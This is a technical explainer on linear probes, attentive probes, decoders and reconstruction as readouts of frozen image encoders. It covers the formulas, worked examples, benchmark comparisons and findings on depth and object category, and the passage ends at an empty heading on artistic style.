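# Linear probes and other readouts of image models: what they recover and where they mislead

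## What is a linear probe of an image model, and how is one trained?

A linear probe is a small predictor trained on the internal activations of a neural network whose own weights stay fixed. In work on images, the network is usually an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers. The probe uses those numbers to predict something about the picture, such as the kind of object in it or the distance to a wall. If the predictions are accurate on pictures the probe wasn't trained on, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover that property. Researchers use probe scores to compare image encoders and to study what information a model carries at each stage of processing.

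### From a picture to features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for a given image are the image's features at that layer.

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition until about 2020. Each layer slides small filters across the image, with the same weights at every position, and records how strongly each filter responds there. The features form a grid with a height, a width and one channel per filter. ResNet-50, a widely used example, ends with a 7 × 7 grid of 2,048 channels.

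*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which most current image encoders follow. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector marking the patch's position to form a patch token. It also puts an extra vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, an attention step mixes a weighted combination of all the tokens into each token, and a small network then transforms each token separately. After the last layer, the CLS token serves as a summary of the whole image. The smallest version in the paper, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, so each layer holds 197 × 768, or about 151,000, numbers per image.

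That is a lot of input for a simple predictor, so researchers usually pool the features into one vector per image. They can take the CLS token alone, average the patch tokens or, in a convolutional network, average each channel over the grid. Averaging discards spatial layout. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) note that a probe on averaged tokens can fail to find which way a pedestrian faces even though the arrangement of the patches would give the answer. For such questions they also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors. For properties that vary across the picture, such as depth, researchers can skip pooling and apply the same linear predictor to every patch token. They can also use attentive probes, which learn which tokens to combine.

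When a model is frozen, its weights do not change while the probe trains. If they did, training would reshape the features to suit the new task, and the score would reflect what the model could learn rather than what the probe could read from its existing features. Freezing also saves a lot of computation, because researchers can run each image through the network once and store the result. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, processed about 100 images a second when running ResNet-50 and about 6,000 a second when reading stored features from disk.

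### The formulas and the fitting

Write h for the feature vector of an image. A probe for classes computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b holds one constant per class. Wh + b gives each class a score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct class. Nothing else in the system moves. As Alain and Bengio note, this is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

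Linear probes are much smaller than the models they read. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a probe on ViT-Base features has 769,000 parameters, while the encoder has 86 million. A probe for a single continuous quantity needs far fewer; *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports a depth probe with 769 parameters. Probes are restricted to weighted sums so that any more complex computation must have happened inside the model.

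For continuous quantities the usual choice is ridge regression. Stack the feature vectors as rows of a matrix X and the true values as rows of Y, after subtracting the averages from both. The probe's weights W, now with one column per quantity, minimise

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The solution has a closed form, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. Researchers sometimes use the same formula for classes by coding the right class as +1 and the others as −1, as *Norm or Direction?* (2026) did with ten ImageNet pictures per class.

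The score for a continuous probe is often R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, used a variant of ridge regression to predict how far each of five fingers bends in a photograph of a hand. With the best encoder's features, the average error was only 6.14 degrees, but R² was 0.559, so the probe left 44% of the variation between hands unexplained.

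Researchers divide the labelled images into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, the size of λ or the layer to read from, and report the score on the test set. Testing on separate images matters because a linear probe with enough features can fit almost any labels, and Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements then mean nothing. A property is decodable if a stated readout (any procedure that turns frozen features into an answer) predicts it on images the readout was not trained on.

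How researchers split the data also matters. Theodoridis and colleagues generated street scenes in a driving simulator and, for most of their tasks, trained on eight simulated towns, validated on a ninth and tested on a tenth, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a familiar street. Shkolnikov's head-pose data came from 20 people, 16 used for training and the other four for testing. The standard ImageNet protocol is less strict. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image encoder of that name, tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and chose the best using the same validation images on which it reports its headline accuracy. It also reports results on newly collected test images and on corrected labels, to check whether this choice had inflated the score.

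### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image, h₁ and h₂, and the probe has to predict whether the image shows a dog. With two classes, the probe needs only one score, s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, and the probability of a dog is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The probe is trained on six images and tested on four.

| Image | Set | Dog? | h₁ | h₂ | s | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
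| 1 | Training | Yes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Training | Yes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Training | Yes | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Training | No | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Training | No | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 6 | Training | No | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Test | Yes | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 8 | Test | Yes | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 9 | Test | No | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Test | No | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

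A straight line separates the six training images perfectly, so the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow and has no minimum without a penalty. Adding 0.325 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the summed cross-entropy puts the minimum at w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0. With these values, the score is h₁ − h₂, and the boundary between the two answers is the line h₁ = h₂. In a real study, researchers would choose the penalty coefficient, 0.325 here, using validation images.

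The probe classifies all six training images correctly and three of the four test images. It misclassifies image 8, which shows a dog but lies on the wrong side of the line. Its held-out accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy to allow for chance, using (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), which here comes to 0.5. With four test images, one changed answer would move the accuracy by 25 percentage points, so real studies use many more.

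### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio named the probe and gave its best-known description, as a thermometer that measures the temperature at many places in a network without disturbing it. They placed linear classifiers throughout three convolutional networks: a small one for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and two large ones, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, for ImageNet. Each probe predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict.

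Alain and Bengio's main finding was that the classes become easier to separate linearly with depth. In ResNet-50, probes on the input pixels had an error rate of 99%. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one point. Input size could explain part of this trend, because they averaged each channel over the grid, which gave the probe one number per channel, and later blocks have more channels. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so input size cannot explain the whole trend.

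A layer can only work with what the previous layer passes on. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. So the last layer of ResNet-50 cannot contain more information about the object than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio concluded that a probe measures linear separability rather than information content. Linear separability here means how easily a linear classifier can get the answer from the features, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. Alain and Bengio are a little inconsistent about this, since they also describe probing as a way to find out whether part of a model contains any information about a factor.

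Some of a probe's success can come from the network's architecture and the probe's own training. When Alain and Bengio trained probes on the digit network before it had learned anything, the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. Later studies therefore often report a random-weights baseline, which is the same readout on an untrained copy of the model.

Probe accuracy does not always rise with depth. Alain and Bengio probed networks for the same labels they were trained to predict, and that training pushes the final layer to make those labels linearly separable. There is less reason to expect a rise for other properties, or for encoders trained in other ways. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran nearly 90,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision transformers and 18 image datasets, and found that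 the final layer's output is often not the best place to probe.

### Ranking encoders and asking what they represent

Researchers now use probes for two different purposes. One is to rank encoders, a use slightly older than the word "probe". Earlier in 2016, Zhang, Isola and Efros, in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to colour grey photographs and then froze it. They fitted linear classifiers for ImageNet classes to each convolutional layer to compare its features with those from other training methods. This test was routine by 2020, when Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, reported 76.5% accuracy for an encoder trained without labels. They describe accuracy on the test as "a proxy for representation quality".

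The other use of a probe is to find out what a particular model represents. For this, researchers choose images that isolate the property they want to study. Theodoridis and colleagues, for example, rendered street scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present, or in which way the pedestrian faces, and trained a separate probe at every layer.

A high rank on the first test does not answer the second question, because the ranking score covers only one set of labels. *DINOv3* shows how much two properties can differ, using linear readouts of three frozen encoders. PEcore and SigLIP 2 were trained on images paired with text, while DINOv3 was trained on images alone.

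| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (higher is better) | Depth error on indoor scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 0.494 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 0.309 |

The encoders' ranking on ImageNet reverses on depth. Their ImageNet scores are nearly equal, yet PEcore's depth error is almost double DINOv3's. Because the encoders differ in size and training data, the table can't show what causes the gap, but it does show that depth performance can't be inferred from an ImageNet score. Results can also differ between two geometric tasks. Shkolnikov found SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 statistically equivalent on finger angles, with R² values of 0.559 and 0.556. On head pose, using the same kind of averaged features, DINOv3 reached 0.607 and SigLIP 2 only 0.455.

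Even when used only to rank encoders, a linear-probe score is an imperfect guide to how well they will work in a larger system. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined each of 70 image encoders to three language models and measured how well the combined systems answered questions about images. The rank correlation between the encoders' linear-probe scores and the combined systems' performance was between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They gave linear probing the same computing budget as nearly all the other evaluation methods they compared, so a probe trained for longer might do somewhat better.

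A flaw that raises every encoder's score by the same amount, such as a task that random features already half solve, can leave a ranking of encoders unchanged, but it undermines a claim that a model represents depth or orientation. That claim depends on how the model's score compares with the score from random features, and on whether the probe picked up the property itself or something that merely accompanies it in the images.

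## Which readout should be used, and how much does the choice change the result?

A frozen encoder's score depends on the readout as well as on the encoder. On one species-recognition test, the same encoder scores 43% with a linear probe and 71% with an attentive probe. Readouts differ in how much computation they can do on the features. The weakest only compare one image's features with another's, and the strongest are neural networks that turn features back into pictures.

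### Comparing features without training

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two feature vectors a and b as a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier can use it to label a new image. It stores the features of the training images, finds the k most similar to the new image's, and takes a vote among their labels.

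k-NN has no weights to fit, so it cannot down-weight irrelevant parts of the features. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports results for k-NN and three trained probes on the same frozen encoders. One encoder was DINO, which learns by making different crops of an image produce matching summary vectors. On ImageNet, k-NN scored 76.1% with DINO's CLS token but only 54.6% with the average of its patch tokens. Linear probes scored 77.5% with the CLS token and 71.4% with the average, so the averaged patch tokens contained much more information about the object than k-NN could recover.

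In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) computed the directions in which patch tokens vary most and found one kind of irrelevant variation that affects such comparisons. In six encoders trained partly by filling in masked patches, some of the leading directions tracked a patch's horizontal or vertical position, even when the image was synthetic noise. Two encoders trained without masking showed no such pattern. Suppressing the position-tracking directions improved k-NN results on patch tokens. A trained linear probe can do much the same by giving them little weight.

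### Learning which patches to read

A linear probe takes a pooled vector h that the researcher chose in advance, whereas an attentive probe learns how to compute h. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen attentive probes and proposes a compact one.

Write the N patch tokens, with D numbers each, as the columns of a matrix X. The probe has M learned vectors of length D, the queries u₁ to u_M. Each query gives every patch a weight:

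a_j = softmax(Xᵀu_j).

The weights are positive and sum to one, so Xa_j is a weighted average of the patch tokens. A learned matrix V_j with D/M rows shortens this average, and the probe joins the M short vectors into one:

h = [V₁Xa₁; …; V_M Xa_M], p = softmax(Wh + b).

An attentive probe is not linear in the features, because the weights it gives the patches depend on the image. If every weight were 1/N, it would be a linear probe on averaged patches.

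For C classes and D-dimensional features, a linear probe has C(D + 1) parameters. The attentive probe adds MD for its M queries and D² for the V matrices. With ViT-Base features (D = 768), 1,000 classes and 32 queries, the attentive probe has 769,000 + 24,576 + 589,824 parameters, or about 1.38 million. The table gives Psomas and colleagues' ImageNet results for the masked autoencoder (MAE), an encoder that learns by predicting the pixels of hidden patches.

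| Readout on MAE (ViT-Base) | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged patches | 769,000 | 66.7% |
| Linear, CLS token | 769,000 | 67.7% |
| Attentive, one query and no V matrix | 769,769 | 71.7% |
| Attentive, 48 queries, h cut to 96 numbers | about 208,000 | 70.3% |
| Attentive, 32 queries | about 1,383,000 | 75.6% |

Extra parameters can't explain most of the gain. A single query adds only 769 parameters to the probe on averaged patches and raises accuracy by five points. The version with 48 queries beats both linear probes while using about a quarter as many parameters.

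Differences of about a point need more caution. Psomas and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0% by adding a learned matrix between plain averaging and the classifier. Two linear steps are equivalent to one, so the larger probe could not compute anything new, and the improvement must have come from how the probe was fitted.

### Why masked-image encoders gain most

MAE's training hides about three quarters of an image's patches and compares the predicted pixels with the real ones, patch by patch. This objective doesn't reward summarising the image in a single vector, so information about an object can stay in the tokens of the patches that cover it. If a bird covers 20 of 196 patches, averaging gives its tokens about a tenth of the total weight, while an attention query can give them most of it.

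Psomas and colleagues found some support for the idea that attentive probes work by finding the object. They replaced one query's weights at a time with uniform weights and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further for queries that had concentrated on the area inside the box marking the object, although this is only a correlation.

DINO's objective acts directly on its CLS token, a summary vector, so the token already contains much of the information a classifier needs. An attentive probe therefore adds less, as these ImageNet scores from Psomas and colleagues show.

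| Encoder | Training | k-NN | Linear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Base | Masked patches | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| SimMIM, ViT-Base | Masked patches | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| CAPI, ViT-Large | Masked patches | 76.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| DINO, ViT-Base | Global vector | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | Global vector | 64.8% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| DINOv3, ViT-Base | Both | 83.0% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
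| CLIP, ViT-Large | Matching images to text | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DiT, extra large | Generating images | 8.3% | 32.7% | 57.0% |

DINOv3 also trains on masked patches but gains only 0.4 points, so masking alone does not cause the poor linear scores. Unlike DINOv3, MAE and SimMIM have no objective for the whole image. DiT, an image generator, also lacks one and gains the most, 24.3 points.

Two rankings change under the attentive probe. MAE overtakes BYOL by 0.5 points, and CAPI overtakes CLIP by 0.2 points. Neither change is strong evidence that one training method is better, because the margins are small and BYOL uses a different architecture. In their conference talk, Psomas and colleagues also showed MAE overtaking DINO, but they compared a large MAE with a base-sized DINO. When the two models are the same size, the attentive probe reduces DINO's lead from 9.6 points to 2.2 but does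 not reverse it.

Lowe and colleagues provide a better-matched comparison. The encoders below are all base-sized vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and for each type of probe the researchers chose from the same 25 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. Their attentive probe is larger than the one above because it has a small nonlinear network after the attention step. The scores are for iNaturalist 2021, a test of telling similar species apart. The linear column gives the better of the CLS and averaged-patch probes.

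| Encoder | Training | Linear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimDINOv2 | Several views of each image | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| DINO | Several views of each image | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| iBOT | Several views, plus masked patches | 63.4% | 72.5% |
| Bootleg | Masked patches | 58.3% | 74.2% |
| MoCo v3 | Several views of each image | 57.3% | 68.4% |
| MAE | Masked patches | 43.3% | 70.7% |

Changing the readout moves Bootleg, which Lowe and colleagues introduce, from fourth to first. MAE goes from 20 points behind DINO to slightly ahead. Even DINO gains more than six points here, compared with 0.2 on ImageNet, perhaps because species often differ in small details that a summary of the whole image leaves out.

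The small gains for encoders with a strong global vector are therefore specific to certain tasks. Lowe and colleagues also ran 19 varied classification tasks with only 1,000 training images each. On tasks involving counting, position or orientation, the attentive probe raised DINO's average from 39.0% to 52.0% and MAE's from 42.2% to 58.7%. On everyday photographs, it lowered DINO's average from 69.4% to 62.7%. A larger probe can overfit a small training set, so it does not always score higher on test images.

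The readout also affects how accuracy appears to change with depth. In the 12-layer MAE encoder, Psomas and colleagues found that linear accuracy rose from 45.8% at layer 6 to 67.7% at layer 12. Attentive accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 75.6%, and was slightly higher at layer 10 than at layer 12. The attentive scores suggest that much of the change after layer 6 is in how the information is spread over the tokens. Someone using only the linear probe might instead conclude that information about the object's class emerges mainly in the encoder's second half.

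### Decoders for every part of the image

Segmentation requires a class for every pixel, and depth estimation requires a distance for every pixel, so the readout has to keep the patches separate. Researchers call this kind of readout a dense decoder. The smallest version is the per-patch linear probe already described. A larger one first passes the tokens through a new transformer block, so that the prediction for one patch can use information from the others.

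Lowe and colleagues compared k-NN, a linear decoder and a decoder with one such block on ADE20K, a segmentation dataset. They divided the overlap between each predicted region and the true region by the total area the two cover, then averaged over classes. MAE scored 17.6%, 24.7% and 35.8% with the three readouts, and DINO scored 19.5%, 27.1% and 36.6%. Both encoders scored around ten points higher with the block than with the linear decoder. DINO's summary vector gave it no special advantage here, because a decoder for individual patches needs both local information and context.

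Rankings can change in this setting too. Among large encoders, data2vec 2.0, which learns to predict the features of hidden patches, scored 30.0% with the linear decoder, compared with 36.6% for SimDINOv2, but it led with the block, at 43.0% compared with 41.6%. The depth errors in the *DINOv3* comparison came from linear readouts, so they also don't show how the three encoders would rank with a stronger decoder.

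When a stronger decoder scores higher, the score alone doesn't show why. The decoder may be collecting information that the encoder had spread over several tokens, or it may be computing something new from those tokens.

### Rebuilding the picture

The most demanding readout recovers the image itself. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) froze several encoders and trained a large vision transformer to turn their patch tokens back into pixels. It compared the results with those of SD-VAE, the image compressor in many image generators, which is trained only to reconstruct images well. It measured quality with a distance between the statistics of the reconstructed and original images, where zero is best.

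| Encoder | Reconstruction distance (lower is better) | Linear ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

The two columns measure different things. MAE gives the best reconstructions but the lowest linear accuracy of the three general-purpose encoders. SD-VAE is the extreme case, with a linear probe accuracy of only 8%. Its codes preserve enough to rebuild recognisable photographs, so the object's class must be recoverable from them in principle. The size of the codes may explain part of the low accuracy, since SD-VAE compresses a 256 × 256 image to 4,096 numbers.

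The other encoders hardly need to compress the image, so it is not surprising that much of the picture survives. For an image of that size, DINOv2 outputs 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total, which is the same as the number of colour values in the image.

These distances compare whole collections of images, so a decoder could score well with plausible but wrong details. Zheng and colleagues' training rewarded realistic-looking output as well as closeness to the original. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a smaller decoder on squared pixel error alone, which doesn't reward inventing realistic texture. They compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, which has the same architecture but adds captioning, masked prediction and other tasks to image–text matching during training. SigLIP 2's features gave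 better reconstructions at all four resolutions they tried. The training data also differed somewhat, so the added tasks may not explain the whole difference.

They also learned one linear map from 1,024 images and their copies with red and blue swapped. When they applied it to every token of new images, their decoder produced pictures with the two colours swapped. A linear operation can therefore change colour consistently in SigLIP 2's features, which a good reconstruction alone would not have shown.

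An image can even be recovered from its features without training a decoder. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, adjusted an image's pixels until the encoder produced the target features. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, this worked even when added noise had reduced the features' correlation with the originals to about 0.3. They propose defining what features represent by what a stated procedure can recover from them. This definition makes the dependence on the readout explicit, but their own procedure is extremely powerful because it runs the encoder repeatedly as it searches. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether anything simpler could use the features.

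### Information that is present and information that is usable

Information theory explains why presence is such a weak finding. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, for an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. Let X be the pixels, Y a property such as the object's class, and t(X) the features. In this notation, the data processing inequality described earlier is

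I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

By the data-processing inequality, an ideal readout would do at least as well on raw pixels as on any layer, so finding information in a layer shows only that the encoder hasn't discarded it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) used the same inequality to make a similar point about language models. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts the consequence that searching for the most accurate probe, with no limit on its complexity, reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the model's representation of it.

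Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with a limited one. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log p for the correct answer that any predictor in V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is

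I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

When a linear probe predicts classes, H_V(Y|X) is the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. When it predicts a continuous quantity, usable information equals R² times the quantity's variance, under a suitable error model. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text of an encrypted message, so encryption removes no information in the ordinary sense. But any realistic reader can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because good features only make existing information easier to use.

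A small example shows the same thing inside a network. Suppose one feature, s, is −1 if a pedestrian stands on the left side of a street and +1 if on the right. Another, d, is −1 if the pedestrian faces left and +1 if the pedestrian faces right. The pedestrian faces the road when s and d differ. If all four combinations are equally common, s and d together carry one full bit of information about whether the pedestrian faces the road. A linear probe can use none of that bit, because any weight on s helps when the pedestrian faces one way and hurts equally when the pedestrian faces the other. If the next layer computes the product s × d, a linear probe there can use the whole bit, even though the ordinary information has not changed.

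Usable information is relative to V, so a statement about it has to name the readout. The definition assumes the best predictor in V, but researchers have to estimate that predictor from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that tightens with more examples and loosens with a richer V. That fits DINO's lower attentive score with 1,000 training images. With unlimited data, a readout that includes the linear probe as a special case would do at least as well as the linear probe.

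### How simple should a probe be?

The pedestrian example shows why researchers usually restrict probes to weighted sums. A small neural network trained on s and d would learn to multiply them and score perfectly. A researcher might then report that the model represents whether pedestrians face the road, when only the probe had combined the two facts. This mistake is less likely when the positive result comes from a linear probe.

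The choice of readout sometimes makes little difference. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy across models without changing the conclusions, and it used linear probes for this reason. The reversals on iNaturalist show that it isn't safe to assume this in general.

The main reply is that a network's later layers aren't limited to linear operations either. Every transformer block contains an attention step and a nonlinear network, so the next block could easily use information that a linear probe misses. At layer 6 of MAE, giving the probe one attention step raised its score by 24 percentage points, and the encoder has six more blocks, each with its own attention step. A linear probe has a special justification in a network like ResNet-50, whose last step is a linear classifier, but not in the middle of MAE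 or when a language model receives the patch tokens.

This reply is right about failures, because I_V can be low for linear probes and high for the next block at the same time. But it does not justify using probes of unlimited size. Twelve new blocks trained on raw pixels would be another vision transformer, and we would learn nothing about the frozen encoder from its accuracy. Any limit between one block and twelve is partly arbitrary, so it is especially important to compare a powerful readout with the same readout on pixels or on an untrained encoder.

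Researchers on language models have proposed several ways to avoid choosing a single level of probe complexity. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a measure based on description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the features, which increases with both the probe's complexity and its errors. *Pareto Probing* recommends reporting accuracy across a range of complexities. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) focuses on the complexity of the task instead of the probe, and proposes a measure that is zero without training data and approaches ordinary mutual information as the data grow.

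For image models, Psomas and colleagues come closest to following the *Pareto Probing* recommendation by plotting accuracy against the number of parameters. On MAE, accuracy rises steeply once the probe can weight patches differently, then levels off. Their compact attentive probe is more accurate than a full transformer block and uses less than a tenth of the computation. A single attention step can therefore recover most of the ImageNet class information that a linear probe on MAE misses.

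The right readout depends on the claim. A linear probe suits the claim that an encoder has made a property explicit, provided the researcher states which tokens the probe reads. If a later component attends to all the patches, as an attentive probe does, the attentive probe is a better guide to what that component could use. The claim that an encoder has lost some information requires the strongest readout available, and even that readout may fail only because it had too little training data.

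## What have readouts found inside image models, and at which depth?

Readouts have recovered object category, scene depth, surface orientation and artistic style from frozen image models, often ones trained without labels for those properties. The best layer to read depends on the property and the model. In some encoders trained on images and text, the last layer is a poor choice for reading spatial properties.

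### Object category

Researchers have tested for object category more than any other property. *DINOv3* reports that a linear probe on a leading encoder trained without labels scored 38.2% on ImageNet in 2018, about 50 points below DINOv3 in 2025. The paper also tests its ImageNet probe on pictures unlike the training photographs. The probe scored 79.0% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, compared with 66.4% for the previous version, DINOv2. It scored 71.3% on sketches of ImageNet classes. A probe that relied mainly on typical backgrounds or photographic texture would probably do much worse on both tests.

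### Depth, surface orientation and matching points

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) compared how well frozen models support three-dimensional tasks. They saw no reason why a model should encode depth linearly or in a single layer, so they trained a convolutional decoder that reads four layers at once. For indoor scenes, the decoder divides depths from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins and predicts a probability for each. A similar decoder predicts the direction each visible surface faces.

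| Model | Training | Depth error in metres (lower is better) | Orientation within 11.25° (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.331 | 62.0% |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 0.424 | 39.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 0.480 | 58.3% |
| SAM | Outlining objects | 0.567 | 46.4% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 0.660 | 44.6% |
| CLIP | Matching images to text | 0.945 | 28.9% |

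El Banani and colleagues concluded that most of these models encode the visible surface, with image–text encoders the exception. CLIP's depth maps were blurry and seemed to reflect rough regularities, such as the floor being close to the camera. DINOv2's lead on indoor scenes calls for some caution because its developers used this dataset to guide their selection of training images, but DINOv2 also came first on a separate collection of photographed objects.

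Models that did well on depth usually did well on surface orientation, with correlations above 0.82 across models. El Banani and colleagues took this as a sign that both tasks measure one ability. Within DINOv2, however, the depth and orientation errors correlated at only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. If both decoders used the same internal map of the surface, we might expect their errors to coincide more often. El Banani and colleagues explain the weak correlations by suggesting that the two tasks depend on different visual cues.

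A model with a stable three-dimensional description should also give the same physical point similar features when the camera moves. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training anything. They matched each location in one view of a scene to the location with the most similar features in another view, then kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches. With features from layer 6 of 12 in DINOv2, 47% of matches were correct when the camera had turned less than 15 degrees, but only 8% when it had turned more than 60. The last layer did worse on the small turns, at 37%, and slightly better on the large ones, at 11%.

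On chairs, Stable Diffusion tended to match a leg to the wrong leg in a similar part of the picture, which suggests that its features combine the type of part with its position in the image. El Banani and colleagues concluded that the models' features are consistent across similar views but not in three dimensions.

DINOv3 improved on these results. Its linear-probe depth error was 0.309 metres, compared with 0.372 for DINOv2 on the same indoor scenes. In matching points between photographs of the same object, following El Banani and colleagues' procedure, DINOv3 scored 64.4% and DINOv2 60.1%. These scores combine small and large changes of view, so they don't show whether DINOv3 is still weak on large ones.

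### Scene geometry inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture matching a text prompt remains. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether the model computes the layout of the scene during this process, although its training included no depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 246 for training probes and 371 for testing. Generated scenes have no true distances to measure, so the labels came from one network that estimated relative depth in the finished picture and another that outlined its main object.

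They trained linear probes on the model's attention layers at every step. The outline scores in the table measure how much the predicted outline overlaps with the label, where 1 is perfect. The depth errors are in relative units, so they can't be compared with the errors in metres above.

| Features | Outline overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
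| Random-weights baseline, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The baseline row shows the best result from any layer, while the other rows average over layers, so the comparison if anything understates the effect of training. By step 5 the probes were nearly as accurate as at the end, even though the picture still looked like noise to a person. Features from Stable Diffusion's image compressor, which handles the same noisy picture, gave an overlap of only 0.15 at that step, so the probes were predicting a layout that was not yet visible.

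Chen and colleagues then edited the activations to move the main object in each test picture. They chose five new positions per picture, each shifted by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline, then let the model finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 in the original picture. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the median mismatch from 1.02 to 0.63. They concluded that the model uses these representations to compose the picture.

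They compared their results with unedited pictures, but not with the results of equally large edits in arbitrary directions. Still, an arbitrary edit is unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, so this is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe score alone.

El Banani and colleagues later tested a newer version of Stable Diffusion on real photographs. It came close to DINOv2 on surface orientation, as the first table shows. It was among the best models at matching points on objects when the view changed slightly, but among the worst when the view changed a lot. So the model seems to represent the scene's geometry from one viewpoint.

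### Artistic style

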